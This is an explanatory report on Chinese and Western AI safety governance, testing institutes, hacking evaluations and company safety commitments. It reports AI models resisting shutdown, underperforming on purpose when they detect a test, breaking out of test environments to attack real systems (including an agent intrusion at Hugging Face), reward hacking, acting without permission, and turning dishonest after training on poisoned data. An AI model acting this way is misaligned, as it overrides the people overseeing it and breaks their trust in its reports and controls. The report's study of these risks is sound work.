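### Loss of control in the safety framework

TC260 has dealt with severe risks mainly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published in three versions. It released *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, TC260 said it could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. This was one distant possibility in a document mostly about more ordinary risks.

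Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, TC260 refined its classification of risks and introduced principles for grading them by severity. It also described the loss-of-control scenario more specifically, as one in which AI makes a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquires resources and seeks power, and it added a new governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control.

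The latest version came out on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the Xinhua news agency's website. The main change is that TC260 now says models have reportedly already behaved this way. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately performed worse when they recognised that they were in a test, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no companies, but the last example closely resembles the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

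TC260 also writes in the preface that AI is beginning to accelerate its own improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what they can foresee and control. It calls for research into shared international norms on catastrophic risks. New sections cover agents, robots, and cyberattacks that an agent might launch by itself while pursuing a legitimate task.

An appendix covers how to manage agents. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, each agent should have its own identity and only the access it needs. A person should approve the agent's riskiest actions, and the operator should cancel its credentials when retiring it. The commentary compares this to managing employees.

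TC260 is even-handed about open and closed models. It raises the usual concerns about open weights, but also notes that outsiders can hardly audit a closed model's safeguards.

In version 3.0, TC260 also calls promoting innovation the first priority, and it lists foreign export controls among the safety risks because they could cut off the supply of chips and software. Because the Chinese government considers American chip controls an AI safety problem, it will bring a different agenda to safety talks than the US government does.

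No version of the framework is binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as a toolbox rather than hard law. But it can still affect companies. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng says regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark when overseeing AI products. Sheehan and Singer regarded version 2.0 as a possible preview of later standards and regulation, and some of these have begun to appear for agents.

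### Newer rules for agents and companions

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. According to AI Safety in China, this was the first revision of the 2017 law, and it added an article on AI. Under the article, the state is to support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article puts AI safety into national law, but it gives tasks to the government and sets no specific duties for developers.

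On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the policy, developers are to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know which decisions an agent is making by itself and keep the final say.

News reports describe these as requirements, but *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal analysis on Mondaq, classifies the text as a policy document. It attributes companies' legal risk to existing law instead. For example, if a customer-service agent should only look up orders but has such broad permissions that it starts issuing refunds, the company that deployed it could be liable under contract, consumer protection or data law, whether or not the agent policy is enforceable.

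The rules on human-like services are binding. The CAC and four other agencies published them in April 2026, and they have applied since 15 July. They cover services that offer continuous emotional interaction, such as AI companions, but not tutoring bots or office assistants. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use the services.

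In an earlier draft, the agencies wanted a human to take over the conversation in an emergency, such as a user talking about suicide. The final text only requires the company to take "necessary" measures and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The CAC dropped the requirement that companies would have found hardest to meet at scale, and it strengthened protections for children.

China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Its content isn't settled, but a 90-page report from TC260 earlier in the year gives some idea of the committee's thinking. The report identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. Most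 are everyday threats, such as leaked data, tools used without permission and failures that spread from one system to another. But TC260 also proposes limits on how independently an agent can act, and ways for people to intervene. If those limits become mandatory, China will have its first binding technical rules on a risk close to loss of control.

### A general AI law

China has no general AI law, and the government has not announced a date for one. Scholars have published at least three model laws. The third, from Nanjing University in April 2026, is 13 pages long, while the others are about 30 pages each. It is meant to set out principles, with later regulations filling in the details. It would ban uses such as large-scale unlawful surveillance, and set stricter rules for AI that affects people's lives, rights or critical infrastructure.

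The same month, two articles in state media argued against a unified law on the grounds that "conditions are not ripe" and that a comprehensive statute would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. Sun Xiaobo, a senior foreign ministry official, told a UN meeting in the summer of 2026 that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation. That commits the government to very little, and for now it seems likely to keep regulating one kind of service at a time.

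### Western law, point by point

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which largely follows it, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares these laws with China's binding rules for public chatbots.

| | China | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
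|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers that train models with over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Largely as in California |
| Severe risks | None named in the standard test | "Systemic" risks; the EU's code of practice names weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Catastrophes involving weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised AI, or an AI evading control | Largely as in California |
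| What developers publish | The service's purpose and limits, with a summary of its model | A summary of the training data | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework |
| Who checks | The company or its hired assessor, then the CAC | The developer, then the EU's AI Office | The developer; the state attorney general can sue | The developer; a new state office oversees it |
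| Penalty | Suspension of the service; fines up to 10 million yuan in the worst cases | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The thresholds in the Western laws matter for Chinese companies because a model like DeepSeek-V3 falls below them. It took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the calculation in the third section, which is a third of the EU's threshold for extra duties and a thirtieth of California's. The more efficiently a developer trains, the more capable its model can be without exceeding either threshold. However, the European Commission can apply the extra duties to a model below the EU threshold if it judges the model to be just as risky. In California, a start-up with little revenue is exempt from most of the duties even if it trains a very large model.

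These laws still apply to developers who publish their models' weights. The EU exempts many open models from part of the paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. California's duties depend on how a company trained its model and how much it earns. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The Chinese registration system has no equivalent requirement, which is an important difference because American developers tend to hold back finished models for a long time.

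China is stricter before launch, when officials can stop a chatbot from being released. In California, a developer publishes its own assessment and decides when to launch. After a serious safety incident, it has 15 days to inform the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The EU's AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model and ultimately restrict it, but developers don't need approval before launching.

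The fines also differ greatly in size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe $600 million under the EU's rules and $1 million for one violation in California. The largest fine under China's amended Cybersecurity Law is about $1.4 million, but a consumer company would lose far more if its chatbot were suspended.

Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315. The United States has no federal counterpart to these state laws. The United Kingdom has no law on frontier models either, and UK AISI tests models before release only when developers agree. On paper, a British developer has fewer legal duties than a Chinese developer before launching a chatbot.

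### Is it only censorship?

Some Western critics dismiss all of this as censorship, and the standard contains some evidence for that view. The first item under its heading on core socialist values is inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, and that heading alone requires at least 400 test questions and 1,600 blocked keywords.

But the same heading includes terrorism and pornography, which Western platforms also remove, and 23 of the 31 risks fall outside it. A chatbot can also fail because it discriminates against women, reveals personal data or gives bad medical information. The rules on companions protect children from harms that worry American parents too. The objection is therefore wrong to say "only", but a narrower complaint is correct. So far, none of China's binding rules requires a developer to find out whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe.

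Defenders can reply that China has built a regulatory system it could apply to severe risks. It has a register of services, pre-launch tests, hired assessors and officials who can refuse approval. TC260 could add a heading for weapons or hacking to the standard without new legislation. Officials already recognise the risks, as Sheehan and Singer found in version 2.0 of the framework. Tse thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree on what the risks are but differ in how they frame and rank them.

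Testing for dangerous capabilities would require a different kind of test, though, not just a new list of questions. An assessor can check for forbidden speech by reading one answer at a time, but to find out whether a model can break into a company's network, a tester has to let it work for hours with tools in a sealed environment, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. For an open-weight model, the tester also has to try to train away its refusals. The duty to test would also have to begin earlier than registration does now, because a dangerous model can do damage inside its developer's own systems or through copies that anyone can download. China could make all these changes, and its officials have more practice at approving models before launch than any Western regulator.

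### How well does China enforce its rules?

Chinese regulators act on content and consumer harms. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) counted 302 registered generative AI services at the end of 2024. It reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse. Shortly before the rules on humanlike services took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable their humanlike custom agents, according to the South China Morning Post. Large companies evidently expect the CAC to enforce such rules.

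The technical requirements are probably harder to enforce. The company writes most of the questions it is tested on, although officials ask some of their own. CSET, introducing its English translation of the standard, questions how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. Some checks are optional, including one on whether the people labelling safety data have instructions for all 31 risks.

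Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, has acknowledged gaps in testing. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, he says China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak model safeguards. Western institutes do similar safeguard testing when they try to jailbreak a model. Another official describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Wang's remarks suggest that third-party verification is still weak.

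In 2025, Geopolitechs observed that the CAC had been slow to issue new binding rules since the generative AI measures and was instead keeping its influence through TC260's yearly framework. The binding rules on AI companions have since weakened that criticism, but it still holds for severe risks.

Western enforcement on severe risks has barely begun. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and California's law is less than a year old. Both the EU and California rely heavily on what developers report about themselves, so if a developer misjudges a catastrophic risk or plays it down, no one else may know enough to notice.

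## Who studies and tests for severe AI risks in China?

No binding rule in China requires developers to test whether their models could help build weapons, carry out large cyberattacks or escape human control. Research institutes, most with state backing, do this testing instead. Their tests resemble British and American ones, and they have published some unflattering results about Chinese models. But none appears to have the power to demand access to a model before its release. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can hold back a chatbot, but it checks mainly for forbidden content and everyday harms.

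### A network instead of an institute

In February 2025, alongside an AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as China's counterpart to UK AISI and CAISI. Unlike those two, which the British and American governments created as new organisations, CnAISDA links existing ones, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and two research bodies under the industry ministry.

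*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA's history using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and Party documents. After Britain and the United States announced their institutes in late 2023, several Chinese groups seemed to be competing to become the national equivalent. New institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. Because CnAISDA is a network, the government did not have to choose between these groups or build a new agency. Canada, France and India had already adopted the same structure. It also suits a government that wants its AI companies to grow quickly, because CnAISDA can represent China abroad without imposing tests at home.

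In June 2025, CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its leaders said the government supported it, but Singer and colleagues couldn't establish which ministry backed it. In its name, "safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, where three of the people closest to it work. Their access to officials matters more than any testing of models they do. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan runs an institute for AI governance and advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, announced CnAISDA's launch in the South China Morning Post.

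### The institutes that do the testing

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published the most detailed Chinese tests for severe risks. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) also evaluates models and has worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The US government has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to it and makes it harder for Americans to work with it.

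The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is a separate, city-level body. Its director, Zeng Yi, signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In February 2026 his group published its own set of tests for frontier risks in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), under the industry ministry, is the body closest to industry. It runs safety assessments in batches. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it invited companies to register for the first batch of 2026. Because companies choose whether to register, a developer with a worrying model can avoid these assessments.

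*AI Safety in China #24* reports on tests of coding models by "a major state-affiliated think tank", probably CAICT. Most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In a separate report in late 2025, the think tank acknowledged that human-level AI might escape control, but gave this risk a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. TC260 later wrote in its latest safety framework that models had reportedly begun to resist shutdown.

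Concordia AI, which publishes the *AI Safety in China* newsletter, is independent. Ng's *AI Policy in China* describes it as a social enterprise based in Beijing. Besides its annual report on Chinese AI safety, it runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models and tracks the results over time. *AI Safety in China* reported that in the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. An August update reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had released a new version of the platform in July, so a change of method may explain part of the rise.

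### Red lines and yellow lines

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for developers. It pairs each "red line" threshold, which marks an unacceptable outcome, with a "yellow line" that serves as an early warning.

In the laboratory's first test report, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), these lines create three zones:

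- Green: the developer can deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model.
- Red: the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

The framework classifies a model by where it will run, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible. So a hacking ability can be tolerable in a model restricted to a bank's security team but too dangerous in one open to anonymous users.

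The laboratory's report covers seven risk areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that runs beyond human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Version 2.0 of the framework sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control.

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't follow the instructions for the yellow zone, because it no longer controls who uses the model. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a companion guide to address this problem, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They advise developers of open models to set more cautious thresholds, so that a capability acceptable in a monitored service might count as a warning in a model anyone can download. They also add a fourth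 question, about how well society could withstand the harm.

The guide leaves out loss of control on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That is a weak reason, because if testers discover after release that a model evades shutdown, its developer can withdraw a closed model, but copies of an open one will keep running. Tse and colleagues themselves stress that nobody can reverse an open release. Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its best models, also has a commercial interest in the subject. But its involvement makes it more likely that at least one leading Chinese developer will use the guide.

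### What the Shanghai laboratory found

In its July 2025 tests, no model crossed a red line in any of the seven areas. None crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or for AI research beyond human control. Most were in the green zone for deception and self-replication, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported the next round, which covered 13 models available by the end of January 2026. Eight were Chinese and five American, with none from DeepSeek. The update had new results for five areas, but none for biological and chemical weapons or for collusion.

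For the hacking tests, Liu and colleagues gave ten of the models professional hacking tools and let them loose in 32 sealed environments:

- Seventeen contained a single machine with one publicly known flaw.
- Seven were networks of several machines. In some of these, only certain machines had flaws, so the model first had to work out which ones it could attack.
- Five required the model to break into one machine and use it to reach the next.
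- Three put a flawed website behind an up-to-date firewall of the kind companies use.

Each model had five attempts per task and passed if one succeeded. That is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 20% of its attempts would pass about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). It is also realistic, because a real attacker can usually try again. The overall score is a weighted average,

0.2*A* + 0.3*B* + 0.3*C* + 0.2*D*

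where *A* to *D* are the scores for the four groups of tasks in the order above. These models did best:

| Model | Single flaws | Several machines | Chains | Firewalls | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.170 |
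| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.153 |

The figures need checking because Liu and colleagues' text and table disagree. They write that no model got past any of the firewalls, but their table lists one success in three for Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax. If the text is right, Claude's overall score falls to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's to 0.21, only slightly ahead of Qwen3-max. They also name a ByteDance model as the weakest, with 0.075, but Grok 4 scores 0.012 in the table.

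Neither contradiction affects the main finding. Every model did worse with several machines than with one, though GPT-5.2 only slightly, and no model scored above 0.133 when it had to use one machine to reach the next. None completed the hardest chain. Since then, Kimi K3 has completed UK AISI and CAISI's simulated network attack once. That was a different test, so it doesn't measure how much models had improved, but it is no longer safe to assume that models can't carry out a long attack.

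### Three experiments on prevention

Liu and colleagues also tried to reduce the risks they measured. For cyberattacks, they had a model play both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it had up to 30 turns to break into a website and report how it did so. As the defender, it read that report, found the faulty code, wrote a patch and restarted the site, with up to three more tries if the patch failed. A patch counted as a success only if it stopped the attack and the site still worked, so the model couldn't succeed by breaking the site. They found that repeating this contest improved the repairs, which is encouraging because the method doesn't require retraining.

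Researchers elsewhere had found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues mixed a small share of such examples into otherwise normal training data. Just 1–5% was enough to make models dishonest on other subjects, and reducing the share made them only slightly more honest.

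If that holds for the large models companies sell, cleaning most of the data isn't enough. China's national standard for chatbots allows training data to pass a manual check with 4% of it unacceptable. The comparison is loose because the standard mainly covers illegal and harmful content, while the experiment used examples that teach bad behaviour. But a developer could follow the standard and still have this problem.

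The last experiment tested AI agents that save memories and build their own tools as they work. Some learned unsafe shortcuts, such as gaming the measure of their success, or reused unsafe tools. Instructions reminding them to be careful gave only superficial protection. This matters for China's planned rules on agents, because such reminders are the cheapest safeguard a company could offer.

### How much research is there?

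In *The State of AI Safety in China* (spring 2024), Concordia AI counted almost 90 technical papers on frontier AI safety from the previous six months. Eleven research groups had written a substantial portion of them. Subjects included how to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, how AI could help people misuse biology and chemistry, and how to test whether a model seeks power or is aware of itself.

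The total depends on which papers Concordia considered relevant to frontier safety. It would be much larger if it included everything Chinese authors write about AI security, and much smaller if it were limited to loss of control. It also counts important and minor experiments equally. Singer and colleagues independently noticed a similar increase by 2023. They point to SALAD-Bench, a Chinese test that includes requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation.

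Concordia published a new edition of its report in July 2026. The recent research covered in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, is on much the same subjects as in the West. In late 2025, the newsletter highlighted papers on safer models for designing proteins and on agents that copy themselves. In 2026, it covered work on the security of agents, AI for science, and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model.

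### The industry ministry's benchmark

The state began building its own test in the summer of 2026. On 13 July, a research centre under the industry ministry invited companies and experts to help create a safety benchmark, with applications due the next day (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The centre said existing frameworks didn't meet the need, and that a standard testing platform would help companies comply with the rules.

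The benchmark is to cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Software will send models many unusual or hostile inputs under human supervision. The aims include fewer invented facts, fewer data leaks and better resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

Chen also reports that the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The national standard for chatbots has the same number of each, so the centre is probably turning that standard into a common test. If so, the benchmark, like the standard, will not cover weapons, hacking or loss of control. It could still be useful, because every developer would face the same questions instead of writing most of its own.

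### How do these bodies compare with Western testers?

UK AISI started with a budget of £50 million a year and had over 100 full-time staff by mid-2025. CnAISDA has nothing comparable and appears to have no budget of its own. Comparing the two budgets would understate China's work, because CnAISDA's member institutes pay for their own tests. Using the institutes' total budgets instead would overstate it, since they also do a great deal of other work.

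Access to models before release matters more than money. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can legally require developers to provide a model, so both depend on developers' agreement. The Shanghai laboratory's published tests used models that were already available, so the results came too late to influence their release. Foreign institutes can also test most Chinese models only after release.

In China, the CAC can stop a launch, but other organisations, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, have the ability to test for severe risks. Nothing suggests that the CAC has asked either of them to test the strongest models before registration. If it did, China would have a stronger system for chatbots than the United States or Britain, where no agency can block a launch because of severe risks.

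Western institutes have published harder hacking tests than their Chinese counterparts. UK AISI and CAISI's simulated attack would take a human expert 20 hours, while most of the Shanghai tasks involve one known flaw on one machine. METR, an American non-profit, focuses on how long a task AI agents can complete without help. It has found that this length has been growing exponentially, which Liu and colleagues cite as a reason to test new models often. METR is more like Concordia AI than like a government institute, since neither METR nor Concordia AI can compel a developer to cooperate.

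Other countries are short of testing too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study led by Zeng Yi and the Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, assesses how prepared 24 countries are for frontier AI risks. Most did relatively well on institutions but worse on technical evaluation and on checking that developers comply. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study relies on public information and doesn't rank countries, so it can't show whether China is better prepared than Britain.

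### Is CnAISDA a diplomatic front?

Critics can cite CnAISDA's own description of its role, which DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* quotes as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with foreign institutes. DigiChina also reports that CnAISDA's website was at first only in English. Singer and colleagues also conclude that CnAISDA's primary function is to represent China abroad, and that the government probably supports it mainly to have a place in international discussions.

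China Media Project raises the deeper objection that the Party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists. If so, a Chinese institute might be unable to publish results that embarrass an important Chinese company. So far, however, the Shanghai laboratory has published poor results for Chinese models, and the tests of coding models found inadequate safeguards in most of them. But these findings don't embarrass anyone in the leadership. A discovery that a national champion's model could help make a pathogen would be a harder test of the institutes' freedom to publish.

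CnAISDA's defenders can point to its members' influence inside China. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, CnAISDA hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear materials. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that TC260 credited leading research laboratories and government-linked technical bodies in version 2.0 of its safety framework. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs a standards group set up in 2026, and someone from CAICT is a vice-chair. Chinese regulators use standards to turn general principles into tests that companies have to pass, so work on standards may be the members' best chance to get severe risks into binding rules.

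The critics seem right about CnAISDA, but wrong if they conclude that nobody in China studies or tests for severe AI risks. In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described CnAISDA as having leading experts but facing obstacles to gaining influence. CnAISDA is therefore a good place for a foreign government to start a conversation about testing, but a joint test would need one of its members, and probably a developer willing to hand over its model.

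## What have Chinese and Western AI companies promised and published on safety?

Companies in both countries have promised to test their models for severe risks and to publish what they find. The main American developers have published far more than the Chinese ones, but they have also weakened their most important promise, which was to stop if a model became too dangerous. No leading Chinese developer made that promise in a published policy of its own, but since August 2026 several have delayed releasing a model's weights or removed hacking skills from a model before releasing it.

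### Two sets of promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces the text and lists the signatories. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original 16. The Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba are in neither group.

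Those two instead signed a Chinese pledge, the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which 17 companies, including Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, agreed to in December 2024. The alliance belongs to CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the wording closely followed the Seoul text and thought the overlap could help companies around the world adopt similar practices.

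Chinese and Western companies' commitments overlap on testing, openness and internal organisation, but not on what a company should do about a bad result. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists six promises in the Chinese text. None of them sets a danger threshold or commits a company to stop.

| | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments |
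|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Inside and outside testers look for severe threats | Testers look for severe threats |
| Thresholds | Each company defines the level of severe risk it would find intolerable | None |
| Stopping | The company won't develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risk below its threshold | None |
| Transparency | The company publishes a safety framework and describes its models' abilities and limits | The company describes its models' abilities and limits |
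| Organisation | The company makes named people responsible for safety | The company sets up a safety and risk management team |
| Other | The company shares some details with governments that it won't publish | The company protects data and infrastructure, and does safety research |

Under the Chinese text, a company could find that its model helps people make weapons, report this and release the model without breaking any promise. The Seoul text rules that out, at least on paper. The UK government announced at the time that companies had agreed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. But each company decides what level of risk is too high, so a company that doesn't want to stop can set that level very high or describe it vaguely.

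In July 2025, DeepSeek and other large Chinese signatories disclosed how they had carried out the commitments. The alliance also drew up a plan for further work, which is not binding on the companies.

### Who has published a safety framework?

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks by June 2026. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral had none.

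Z.ai and Mistral had both signed in Seoul, so both were well over a year late. Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise. In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI published a guide to open-weight models that gives advice to developers in general. It does not specify which results would stop Z.ai from releasing a model.

Having a framework doesn't mean that a company will act on it. The Index's reviewers complained that thresholds are rarely numerical, which leaves outsiders unable to tell when a company has crossed one. They also looked at who could stop a release:

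- OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group.
- It is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.
- Meta gives its board no power over deployment decisions.
- xAI names nobody with the authority to decide, so the reviewers considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

Anthropic's framework was the most detailed. The company has an officer responsible for the framework, and outsiders review the company's risk reports and check whether it follows its procedures.

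### What comes with a new model?

With a major release, American developers usually publish a system card, a long document describing the model's behaviour, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic published a single card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It published both the finding and the threshold, so readers can dispute that conclusion.

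To find out the worst a model can do, the leading developers test a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse requests. They give it tools and try different instructions. They also bring in outside testers and pay people who find ways around the safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found large gaps. No company had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the AI. Almost none had let a truly independent party review its evaluations, and developers paid some of the outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that many of its staff were already using the model before outside testing finished. That is too late for an AI that might escape control, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke out of a test and into Hugging Face.

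Chinese developers publish detailed technical reports too, but most of the detail is about performance. In its model card for Kimi K3, Moonshot explains which coding tool ran each benchmark and which version of the tasks it used. Such notes help others reproduce the scores, but not judge whether the model is safe to release. NIST reports that when UK AISI and CAISI tested K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

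Z.ai came closer to an American system card with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the model's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench, two tests of hacking ability. The Index's reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, including a case in which an agent acted without permission.

For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville searched Chinese developers' technical papers for such cases. The papers describe agents that used network access left open in their test environments, and some that crashed their developers' own infrastructure. None describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or damaged someone else's systems.

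One of the main causes of the American incidents is reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to raise its score instead of doing the task. Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in June that developers can't simply patch this, because it results from training a model for a long time towards an imperfect goal. In October, AI Safety in China covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing it. Chinese researchers therefore study and write about the problem, but their employers publish no framework for dealing with severe incidents.

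Outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese AI companies have had no serious incidents or have kept them private. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed theirs, although they had no general federal duty to do so. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 once broke out of a test environment, but this happened during testing at UK AISI.

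Companies that publish their models' weights may still disclose little else about them. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score how much developers disclose about their data, computing power and monitoring. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from new criteria. DeepSeek and Meta both scored low even though they publish weights. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle, and xAI was near the bottom with 14.

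### The AI Safety Index

The most widely quoted comparison of companies is the AI Safety Index, whose newest edition came out in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence until 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. It used public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. Five of the nine companies answered the survey, but Z.ai was the only Chinese company to do so.

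Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they each knew best. They could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. The panel included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
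| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
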